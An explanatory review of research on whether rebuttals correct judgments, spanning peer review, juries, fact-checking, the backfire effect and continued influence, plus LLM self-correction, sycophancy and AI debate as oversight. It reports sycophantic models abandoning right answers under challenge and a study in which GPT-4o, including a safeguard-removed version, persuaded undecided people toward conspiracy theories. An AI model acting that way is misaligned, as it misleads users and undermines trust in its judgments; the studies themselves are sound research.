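# Do Rebuttals Change Evaluators' Minds? Evidence from People and AI Models

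## What it means for a rebuttal to correct a judgment

A rebuttal is an argument or piece of evidence offered against a claim or an existing verdict. Many institutions build rebuttals into their procedures. Lawyers cross-examine the other side's experts, authors answer the reviewers of their papers, fact-checkers correct politicians, and in some proposals for supervising AI, one system points out the mistakes in another's work. These procedures assume that an evaluator, the person or model that gives the judgment, will judge better after hearing a counterargument. Psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists have tested that assumption in very different settings and reached different answers, partly because they have not always measured the same thing.

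Suppose a researcher reviewing a conference paper gives it a 5 out of 10, mostly because its main experiment looks weak. The authors reply that she misread a figure, and she raises her score to 6. If the authors are right about the figure, she has corrected a mistake, but if the experiment is as weak as she first thought and they merely wrote with confidence, she has given up a sound judgment. The conference's records show the same score change in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether her judgment improved.

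Even a very large record of score changes may not show whether rebuttals corrected reviewers' judgments. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared about 73,000 review scores from before and after authors replied to reviews at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. They raised 17% and 23%, and lowered about 1%. The most common change was from 5 to 6. The conference accepted more than half of the papers whose average rating rose, compared with roughly a tenth of those whose rating stayed the same. But nobody knows what the right scores were, so reviewers may have learned from good replies or given in to persistent authors. They may also have moved towards one another's scores, since disagreement between reviewers of the same paper fell by 9 to 10%, and many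 scores changed within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have written a reply.

Researchers can tell whether a reviewer's judgment improved only if the study includes a right answer to compare it with. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 108 researchers, who reviewed a fake paper. One group saw a frozen frame of an animated graph, in which the paper's method barely beat the baseline (2.23 against 2.21 on a five-point scale). After they scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical error, showed them the working graph with its much better result of 2.63, and let them revise their scores. A control group saw the working graph from the start, and its scores served as the right answer. The first group at first scored the paper's evaluation lower than the control group did, but after the correction the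 two groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable.

That result is somewhat encouraging about reviewers, but every correction in the trial was true, so a participant who believed anything she was told would have received full marks.

### Four outcomes and a second look

If a verdict can only be right or wrong, an evaluator who judges twice can end up in one of four places.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
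|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | Truth kept | Corrupting change |
| **Wrong at first** | Corrective change | Error kept |

A common summary is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after a challenge (a message disputing a verdict already given, with or without reasons). It is nearly useless as a measure of quality because it adds corrective and corrupting changes together. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes SycEval for this. SycEval is an earlier test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to a user's view regardless of its merits. It reports the two kinds of change separately, but its overall sycophancy rate counts both fixing a wrong answer after a valid challenge and abandoning a right one.

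Comparing total accuracy before and after is better, but it still doesn't show how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right answers were spoiled. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) reanalyzes a published result in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems, reviewed its own answers, and ended up with 183 correct. The loss of eight could mean that the model spoiled eight right answers and corrected none of its nine errors, or that it corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen, which would make it a very different evaluator.

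In a study of rebuttals, the experimenter must know the right answers and collect each evaluator's judgment of an item before that evaluator sees the rebuttal. Right answers are easy to find in arithmetic, but a courtroom experiment has to be designed to have them. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) staged a mock trial in which one expert presented strong research and the opposing expert presented weak research. They counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the stronger science, and their mock jurors gave verdicts before and after deliberating. The researchers acknowledge that in a real trial there is usually no such known right answer.

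The third requirement is a second-look control, a comparison condition in which the evaluator answers a second time without having heard any rebuttal. A study needs this control because people and models change their answers when they simply think again. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had medical students diagnose fictional patients, list alternative diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and then decide again. The students changed 17% of their diagnoses even though nobody had argued with them. Of the 70 changes, 30 were corrective and 40 were corrupting.

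With language models the control is easy to run, because an experimenter can take one first answer and continue from it in several ways. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, asked a model yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts. They then either invited it to reconsider, told it that another assistant disagreed, or told it that an assistant specialised in the field disagreed. Any changes the model makes when simply invited to reconsider would probably have happened without the disagreement, so only the difference between that condition and the other two can be attributed to the disagreement.

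### Sensitivity and scepticism

A rebuttal often tries to change a verdict by challenging a piece of evidence. Suppose a lawyer shows that an expert's study had no control group. A juror might trust that study less but trust sound studies as much as before. This response shows sensitivity, which means trusting sound evidence more than flawed evidence. Or she might respond with scepticism, concluding that experts will say anything and trusting both sound and flawed evidence less.

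Scepticism looks like sensitivity when the evidence is flawed. A juror who has grown suspicious of all evidence will make corrective changes in cases that rest on bad evidence and corrupting changes in cases that rest on good evidence. An experimenter who shows this juror only bad evidence will see only the corrective changes. Similarly, Liu and colleagues gave their reviewers only true corrections, so credulity would have looked like good judgment in their study.

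Legal psychologists drew this distinction early. In *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, Penrod and Cutler (1989) showed mock jurors a videotaped trial that depended on an eyewitness, and varied who testified about the weaknesses of eyewitness memory. An expert appointed by the court only made jurors more sceptical. An expert hired by the defence made them somewhat more sensitive to the conditions under which the witness had seen the culprit, but no more sceptical. Two opposing experts had the largest effects on both scepticism and sensitivity. Professionals can also confuse doubt with knowledge. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* (Wise, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey in which American defence attorneys averaged 78% on a test of facts about eyewitnesses and prosecutors averaged 47%, but the gap seemed to come partly from the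 defence attorneys' general distrust of witnesses.

Research on news measures sensitivity and bias separately. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which a total of 194,438 people rated the accuracy of true and false news. Discernment, which corresponds to sensitivity, is the gap between the average ratings of true and false items. Scepticism bias is the extent to which people underrate true news more than they overrate false news. Discernment was large, at 1.12 standard deviations, and scepticism bias was smaller, at 0.32. The two can also change independently, since scepticism bias rose by 0.78 standard deviations when a headline went against a reader's politics, while discernment hardly changed.

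An intervention can therefore work as intended and still have an unwanted effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, in which fact-checks and similar measures reduced false beliefs but also increased scepticism. It is unclear how much weight to give the second finding. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cautions that general scepticism may partly be an artefact of study design, since it can appear when a study contains more false items than true ones.

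### When the changes add up to a gain

Suppose an evaluator has given a batch of verdicts and somebody challenges every one of them. Let *a* be the share of first verdicts that are right. Let *c* be the chance that the evaluator abandons a right verdict when challenged, and *r* the chance that it puts a wrong verdict right. Afterwards the right verdicts consist of the truths that survived, *a*(1 − *c*), and the errors that the evaluator repaired, (1 − *a*)*r*:

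accuracy afterwards = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Subtracting the original accuracy *a* leaves a change of (1 − *a*)*r* − *ac*. This is positive only if

*r*/*c* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

At 60% accuracy, an evaluator must give up wrong verdicts at more than 1.5 times the rate of right ones for challenges to improve accuracy. The ratio to beat rises to 4 at 80% accuracy, 9 at 90%, and 19 at 95%. At 95%, there are 19 right verdicts for every wrong one, so, as Reitich points out, an evaluator who loses more than one in 19 of the right verdicts ends up less accurate even after correcting every error.

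Challenges can lower accuracy even when an evaluator is more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one. Suppose, as an invented example, that *a* = 0.8, *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3. Out of 100 verdicts, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. When challenged, the evaluator abandons 8 of the right verdicts and corrects 6 of the wrong ones, so 8 of its 14 changes are corrupting and accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. This evaluator would seem reasonably discerning to someone who saw it handle one right verdict and one wrong one, because it is three times as likely to change the wrong one. Its accuracy still falls because it started with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

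If the same evaluator starts at 60% on harder material, it loses 6 correct judgments, repairs 12 errors and rises to 66%. The break-even point is *r*/(*r* + *c*), or 75%. Challenges raise accuracy below this point and lower it above. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows mathematically that, if the two rates stay constant over repeated challenges, accuracy approaches this value from any starting point. The invented evaluator would fall from 80% to 78%, then to 76.8%, and so on towards 75%.

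Experiments with language models provide real cases similar to the invented one. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo a set of yes-or-no reading questions, then asked them again without giving a rebuttal. The model abandoned 12.2% of its right answers and corrected 40.6% of its wrong ones, a rate a little over three times as high, yet its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 78.6%. If the experiment had included a rebuttal before the second round and no control, the drop would have been wrongly attributed to the rebuttal.

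A rebuttal should be credited or blamed only for the change in accuracy beyond what reconsidering alone would produce. Suppose evaluators are initially right in a fraction *a* of cases, and after reading a rebuttal they correct a fraction *r* of their wrong judgments and abandon a fraction *c* of their right ones. If those fractions are *r*₀ and *c*₀ when they reconsider without a rebuttal, the rebuttal itself changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)(*r* − *r*₀) − *a*(*c* − *c*₀).

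A model that starts with high accuracy can still improve when challenged. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told small open models that their answers to science questions seemed wrong, without giving a reason. Qwen3-4B started at 85.9% and gained 3.9 points, because it corrected about half of its wrong answers and abandoned only 3.6% of its right ones. OLMo-2 7B started lower, at 76.6%, and lost 1.2 points, though the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. It had corrected wrong answers at almost three times the rate at which it abandoned right ones. Tang and Lin found that two other open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, lost accuracy when a supposed specialist disagreed with them, even though they gave up wrong answers four to six times as readily as right ones.

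The formula itself leaves little to dispute, but one can dispute how far a measured *c* and *r* apply to other cases. Reitich gave one model's worked solutions to another on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions, abandoned 27% of its right answers and repaired 40% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral abandoned 6% of its right answers and repaired 80% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The rates describe how an evaluator responds to a particular source of argument on a particular kind of task, and are not fixed traits of the evaluator.

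So far somebody has challenged every verdict. In practice a critic, the person or system whose task is to find faults, picks targets. Let *q*_wrong be the chance that the critic challenges a wrong verdict and *q*_right the chance that it challenges a right one. If unchallenged verdicts stand, accuracy rises only when

(1 − *a*) × *q*_wrong × *r* > *a* × *q*_right × *c*

The invented evaluator from earlier gives 1,000 verdicts, 800 of them right. If a critic challenges 60% of the wrong verdicts and 30% of the right ones, that makes 120 and 240 challenges respectively. The evaluator then corrects 36 wrong verdicts and abandons 24 right ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 81.2%, even though two thirds of the challenges are to right verdicts. For this evaluator, the challenges improve accuracy as long as the critic is more than a third more likely to challenge a wrong verdict than a right one.

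Targeting a rebuttal at wrong judgments can thus make up for much of an evaluator's weakness. In an extreme case from *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five language models were told whether each of their first answers was right, but not what the right answer was. They kept 97 to 99.9% of their right answers, and all five ended up more accurate than when they had to find their own errors. The number of wrong answers they fixed varied by model. However, the experimenters knew the right answers, while a real critic usually has to guess which judgments are wrong.

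### Judges, debaters and consultants

In much of the recent evidence the evaluator is an LLM judge, a large language model that grades, classifies or chooses between answers. Developers use such judges to score other models on tests, to sort content, and to stand in for human opinion in training new models. They usually check a judge against examples that experts have labelled, which measures only *a*. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, also measured stability. Nine models changed 2 to 9% of their verdicts on average when asked the same question again with no new information, so any claim about the effect of rebuttals has to take that baseline into account. When the models were challenged, their changes were more often corrupting than corrective.

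AI systems can also supply the arguments. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge might be a person or a weaker model that has not read the relevant document or could not solve the problem alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this procedure from another practice also called debate, in which several models discuss a question and vote, with no outside judge to convince.

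Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer, the judge may question the consultant, and nobody argues the other side. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). *Confirmation bias* (2025) says that in their version, the experimenter assigns the consultant an answer to defend, and that answer is correct half the time.

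*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that weak judges did slightly better with an AI consultant than with a debate when the consultant argued for the right answer, and much worse when it argued for the wrong one. Debate's overall advantage therefore depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. Assigning positions by coin toss fixes that rate at one half. It may also make consultancy look weaker than it is, since a consultant free to choose might never have defended some of those wrong answers.

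### Four views

Fact-checking organisations, and many of the social scientists who test their work, hold that people who read a correction believe the false claim less. On this view, *r* is well above zero, and any loss of trust in true claims is small but worth monitoring.

Psychologists who study the continued influence effect argue that a claim can keep shaping people's reasoning after they accept a correction. Someone may report the corrected fact when asked but still draw conclusions from the original claim, so counting changed verdicts can overstate the correction's effect.

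Many researchers who study sycophancy in language models hold that evaluators give in when challenged, whether or not the challenger is right. They consider a judge that readily changes its verdict a liability, especially when its first verdicts were mostly sound. *Jagged Judges* takes this position.

Advocates of debate, from Irving and colleagues onwards, hold that hearing both sides helps a judge who could not have decided alone. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and it may be much easier to follow an argument about where a mistake is than to find it without help.

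## The case that fact-checks and corrections work

People who defend fact-checking usually claim that most people who read an accurate correction move some way towards the facts, including people whose politics give them a reason to resist. They don't think that a correction erases a false belief or changes anyone's vote. Their view was unfashionable for much of the 2010s because two small experiments seemed to show that corrections could strengthen false beliefs.

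### The backfire effect

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. They randomly assigned students to read versions with or without a correction. The students then rated their agreement with the false claim on a scale from 1 to 5.

In autumn 2005, 130 students read an article that quoted President George W. Bush defending the war in Iraq. Some also read a correction describing the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, and no active programme to make them, just before the American invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the article without the correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among the other students, agreement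 fell as expected, from 22% without the correction to 13% with it.

Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' response a backfire effect. They suggested that readers think up objections to an unwelcome fact, and that those who do so vigorously enough end up with more arguments for their old belief than they started with. Distrust of the media would not easily explain the result, because conservatives who ignored the correction out of distrust would have answered like the conservatives who never saw it.

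The same paper contains evidence that backfire is not the normal response. In spring 2006, another 197 students read articles on three topics. A correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired among conservatives, whose agreement rose from 36% to 67%. But when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment with a simpler article and question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. The third topic was a false claim that appealed to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. He had only limited federal funding for it. Moderates and conservatives accepted the correction, while liberals neither accepted it nor became more convinced of the false claim. The two backfires also came from small groups, 33 conservatives in the first experiment and 60 in the tax experiment, counting those who read no correction.

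Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire on a much larger scale. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, deliberately choosing polarised issues on which backfire should occur, and found no backfire on any of them. *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, gives their results by ideology. Corrections produced a significant move towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the remaining issues, the researchers did not detect a response.

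Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported on an earlier draft of that research, in which Wood and Porter had tested 36 topics on 8,100 people and found a backfire on only one, the claim about Iraqi weapons. A simpler phrasing of the test on that claim did not produce the effect. Nyhan and Reifler's original result may therefore have been real, but specific to one claim, one wording and one moment in American politics.

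Nyhan now largely accepts this view. He and Reifler worked with the researchers who had failed to replicate the backfire effect, and found that correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime reduced false beliefs among supporters of both presidential candidates. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) describes backfire as extremely rare and complains that journalists treated a result from two of five experiments as a general law. He thinks false beliefs persist partly because corrections seldom reach the people who hold them. In the weeks before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. The effects of corrections also tend to fade, although *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, published in 2026, reports that simple reminders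 make them last longer.

Corrections may still backfire in unusual conditions. In a simulated WhatsApp conversation about COVID-19 vaccines, a science-based correction backfired in early 2021, when people were very uncertain about the vaccines. A similar correction had no effect on vaccine sceptics in 2024. Three short prompts that directed attention to facts and experts weakened both patterns. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?*, a study of Chinese university students, found that fact-checks failed for some readers but did not backfire. Fear of strengthening a false belief is little reason to withhold a correction today.

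### How much people move

It is easier to show that corrections seldom do harm than to show that they do much good. The best evidence from outside the United States comes from experiments that the two critics of the backfire effect later ran simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They tested 22 fact-checks, including two in all four countries. On average, a fact-check reduced belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, or about 15% of the scale's range. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

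Exposure to the false claims raised belief in them by less than 0.07 points, and the fact-checks lowered it by at least eight times as much. On average, people who read both a false claim and its fact-check therefore believed the claim less than people who read neither. Many participants must have found the claims somewhat believable before the experiment, and the fact-checks reduced that belief too.

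A correction can do little for people who already disbelieve the claim. In another set of experiments, corrections of COVID-19 misinformation reduced belief in it and willingness to share it by about 6 to 11% in Brazil and 5 to 12% in India. The effects were particularly small in the United Kingdom, probably because participants there did not believe the misinformation to begin with. A small average effect can therefore mean either that few people believed the misinformation or that those who did refused to change their minds.

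Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also find that corrections help on average. *How to Unring the Bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 studies and found a moderate correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and holding more accurate beliefs. This is equivalent to a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation between people who received a correction and people who didn't. The effect varied widely. The correlation was 0.27 for health, 0.18 for marketing and 0.15 for politics. It was 0.48 for misinformation invented by experimenters, but only 0.14 for misinformation already circulating in the real world.

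For fact-checking organisations, this last contrast matters more than the overall average. A participant who reads about an invented warehouse fire and learns a few minutes later that one detail was wrong has no stake in that detail and has never heard anyone else repeat it, whereas people who believe that a real election was stolen may have heard the claim many times from politicians they like. Laboratory studies with invented stories help explain how corrections work, but they probably overstate their effect on the false beliefs that people most want to correct.

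Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, looked only at fact-checks of political claims and found a smaller average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was weaker when fact-checkers used a graded truth scale instead of a plain verdict, when they refuted only part of a claim, and when the claim came from an election campaign. The more closely a study resembled how people encounter fact-checks in ordinary life, the closer the effect was to zero. These findings are compatible with Wood and Porter's, since corrections can move people in the right direction on nearly every issue but only slightly on the issues they care about.

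### The dispute over science misinformation

A meta-analysis published in June 2023 seemed to challenge even this modest conclusion. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín pooled experiments on subjects such as vaccines and climate change and concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. In a press release about the article, *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful* (2023), Chan said that people believed the misinformation as much after the debunking as before it.

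They later found that they had miscoded some of the effects. The corrected analysis covers 75 studies and 245 effects, with an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). The interval includes zero, so the main conclusion did not change, and the dispute is about what the 0.11 measures.

An experiment on corrections ideally has three groups. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* is an example: in each trial a participant might see no misinformation, misinformation alone, or misinformation followed by a correction. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, average belief in a false claim is 10 in the group that saw nothing, 70 in the group that saw only the misinformation, and 40 in the group that also saw the correction. There are two sensible comparisons to make:

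- The correction effect compares the corrected group with the group that saw only the misinformation. Belief is 30 points lower, so the correction helped.
- The persistence effect compares the corrected group with the group that saw nothing. Belief is 30 points higher, so some of the misinformation's influence survived.

Chan and Albarracín calculated both kinds of effect, reversed the sign of the persistence effects, and averaged the two kinds to get what they called a debunking effect. In the invented example, the two values are +30 and −30, so the debunking effect is zero, even though the correction removed half of the belief the misinformation had created.

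This holds generally. Let *b*₀ be average belief without misinformation, *b*₁ belief after misinformation, and *b*₂ belief after the correction. If the two effects have equal weight, then

debunking effect = [(*b*₁ − *b*₂) − (*b*₂ − *b*₀)] / 2

This score is zero when *b*₂ lies halfway between *b*₀ and *b*₁, so a correction has to undo more than half of the misinformation's effect to get a positive score. If belief in the example had fallen only from 70 to 50, the score would be −10. Chan and Albarracín describe a negative score as a sign of backfire, but in this case the correction would have lowered belief by 20 points. Backfire in Nyhan and Reifler's sense would require belief to rise above 70.

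Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, argued that this pooling produced the null result. In their view, the correction effect measures whether corrections work, while the persistence effect measures whether they remove all of the misinformation's influence. Hardly anyone in the field thinks they do. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, for instance, describes it as well established that corrections are effective but usually only in part, because people continue to rely on some of the misinformation.

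In a reply published alongside the criticism, Chan and Albarracín (2025) said they had never claimed that corrections had no effect. They reported the correction effect on its own as 0.39 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. So both sides agree that people who see a correction believe science misinformation less than people who see only the misinformation.

Chan and Albarracín defended the pooling, and some of their reasons are good. In ordinary usage, debunking a claim means showing that it is false, which is more than slightly reducing belief in it. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, while 45% measured only correction and 27% only persistence. Pooling let them keep all the experiments, which was useful because their main aim was to learn when corrections work better or worse. They also worry that researchers who report only correction effects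 make the problem look easier than it is, since a small drop in a false belief may leave attitudes and behaviour unchanged.

Their argument from publication bias is weaker. They found signs that disappointing correction effects and small persistence effects had both gone unpublished. The results looked symmetrical when the two sets were combined, which they took as support for combining them. But biases in opposite directions can cancel out in a plot and still be present in the data. The evidence of bias is a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high, but it does little to show that 0.11 is the right estimate of how well corrections work.

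Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, compares the pooled figure to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five more the dieter had wanted to lose, which would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect. Using the corrected data, Simmons estimated a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of −0.39. Chan and Albarracín's estimate of 0.39 for correction comes from a different statistical model. The overall average was slightly positive largely because the dataset contained more correction effects than persistence effects. With equal numbers of each, the average would have been about 0.045.

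Simmons also objects to averaging these experiments at all, an objection that applies to Butler and colleagues' preferred figure too. The experiments corrected different claims in different ways, and some may have been badly designed, so their average does not describe what any particular correction will do. Simmons asks readers to read the individual studies instead of citing any of these averages, including the ones in the post. If this objection is right, it also counts against Walter and Murphy's 0.35. The large experiments by Wood and Porter would then be better evidence than the meta-analyses, because they used similar methods on many issues and reported how often corrections succeeded.

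The pooled null result also depends on the choice of statistical method. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main result with the original data and code, but the effect became statistically significant under other standard methods. In one of their analyses, the data were only about 1.4 times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none, which is almost no evidence either way.

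Of the 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis, Butler and colleagues counted 18 as using it to say that corrections of science misinformation do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the same 52 and accepted only six. Much of the difference comes from papers that Chan and Albarracín excluded because they referred to the debunking effect rather than the correction effect. One of these said that debunking false information is "ineffective on average", which a reader would surely take to mean that corrections do not work.

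Two weeks after the exchange appeared, Albarracín and one of the critics, Briony Swire-Thompson, both signed the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Most of these experiments used the same short correction for everyone. People who believe a conspiracy theory often have specific evidence in mind, which a general correction may not mention. A language model can answer whatever the believer brings up.

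Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether an AI model could argue people out of conspiracy theories. The 2,190 participants were Americans who believed such a theory. They described it and the evidence that convinced them in their own words, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue them out of the theory, and rated their belief again. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated subject, to account for any change that came from rating the belief a second time.

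The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and about a quarter of the participants ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. The reduction had not shrunk two months later. The conversations reduced belief in old theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy as well as recent ones about COVID-19 and the 2020 election, even among people who said the belief was important to their identity. If people mainly believe these theories to satisfy psychological needs, as many psychologists had supposed, a few minutes of argument about evidence should not have reduced belief this much.

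The method might have worked because people trust a machine, because the model was polite, or because it gave good reasons. In a later experiment, *Just the Facts* (2025), the same team varied the model's instructions. The effect persisted under most of the changes but disappeared when they told the model to persuade without facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), participants who were told they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as those who knew it was an AI. Both results suggest that participants responded more to the arguments' content than to the speaker's identity.

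This is perhaps the strongest evidence that corrections work, because participants named beliefs they actually held and the effect lasted. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% true and none false. When participants named conspiracies that really happened, the model did not reduce their belief.

That last finding doesn't establish that participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, because the model could identify which conspiracies were real and argue accordingly. Participants may have weighed the evidence well, or they may have gone along with a fluent model that was right. Like the peer-review trial by Liu and colleagues, the fact-checking experiments tested only true corrections, so they don't show that people would reject a false one.

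### When the model argues for the conspiracy

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version whose safeguards they had removed raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Participants also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy, and trusted AI more afterwards.

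The standard version of GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, produced very similar results. Two other measures worked better. When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate information, it was much less able to increase belief in conspiracies. And when participants who had been persuaded then had a corrective conversation, in which the model explained what was wrong with the earlier arguments, they lost their new belief in the conspiracy.

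The two sets of experiments are not perfectly comparable because the 2024 participants already believed their theories, whereas the 2026 participants were undecided and so probably easier to move in either direction. The results therefore don't show that a model could strengthen a firm disbelief as easily as it weakened a firm belief. The GPT-4o results also don't show how readily a newer model would comply with a request to argue for a conspiracy theory.

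Still, the objection to the optimistic view is serious. If an undecided person moves about as far towards a false theory as away from it, depending on the model's instructions, then a large average response to corrections is not evidence of good judgment. Defenders of fact-checking can reply that the instruction to be accurate made a large difference, so the truth has an advantage when speakers must keep to it. Professional fact-checkers work under such a rule, and their readers benefit from it even if they could not have spotted a false fact-check. When a speaker is under no such rule, evaluators need some other protection, such as an opponent who is free to reply or a check on the speaker's claims.

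## The case that corrected claims keep their influence

Most fact-checking experiments ask people whether a claim is true. In ordinary life, people more often use claims to decide who is to blame or what to do next, and psychologists look for the continued influence effect in decisions like these. If the effect is large, a juror or reviewer who accepts that a claim is false may still give the verdict it supported.

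### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced in 1988 about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students the story as a booklet of 13 short messages and told them not to turn back. Early on, a fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire. A police investigator then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Other messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. In the retraction, the same investigator reports that the closet was empty before the fire.

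Some students read the retraction immediately after the false report, and others read it several messages later. A third group never read about the paint, because in their version the investigator reported an empty closet from the start.

All the students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions tested their memory of facts in the story, and ten more required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse a claim. The last two were about whether they had noticed a correction. A coder who did not know each student's group counted the inferences consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas.

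Students who had never read about the paint still made 1.3 of these inferences on average, because answers that only blamed carelessness also counted. Students who read the late retraction made 3.5, and those who read the immediate one made 4.0. Over 90% of each retraction group remembered the retraction, and excluding those who forgot it did not change the pattern.

The students who read the immediate retraction used the paint as much as the others did, even though they had little time to draw conclusions from it before the retraction and learned of the smoke and explosions only afterwards. They had probably gone back to the paint after learning that it was never there, rather than failing to track down all the conclusions they had drawn from it earlier.

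This version of the experiment measures the persistence effect but not the correction effect, because it has no group that reads the claim without a retraction. In experiments that include such a group, a retraction alone typically halves references to the false claim, but it can be much less effective. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, included such a group in an experiment with another 61 students. Those who read no retraction made an average of 3.88 inferences consistent with the claim about paint, compared with 3.40 for those who read one and 1.13 for a baseline group. The retraction removed less than a fifth of the claim's effect, and this reduction was not statistically significant.

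### Four explanations

Psychologists have proposed several reasons for this, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | Why people go back to the claim | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the story | Nothing else explains what happened | Another explanation |
| Failed retrieval | The correction does not come to mind in time | A reminder |
| Familiarity | The claim feels true because they have met it before | A correction that repeats the claim less |
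| Distrust | They do not fully believe the corrector | A more credible corrector |

The gap explanation has the most direct experimental support. The baseline group in the 1993 experiment also read about paint and gas cylinders, but as goods on sale in a shop across the street. Four in five could recall this when asked, yet the group rarely used it to explain the fire. The effect therefore required paint to be a possible cause of the fire, not just something readers had in mind.

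Johnson and Seifert then tested, with 81 more students, whether a different cause could replace the paint as an explanation. Students who read only that the closet was empty made an average of 4.14 inferences that fitted the paint, nearly as many as the 4.32 made by students who read no retraction. Students who also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums made 2.60, close to the 2.10 made by a group that read about the arson evidence but never about the paint.

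This is good evidence that an alternative explanation works better than a bare denial, but the experiment doesn't show how much the denial contributed. Every group that read about the paint and then the arson evidence also learned that the closet was empty, so the arson evidence alone might have made students rely less on the paint. The alternative also didn't eliminate the paint's influence. Students who read it still mentioned the paint or cylinders an average of 3.25 times without noting the correction, compared with 0.29 times among those who had never read about them.

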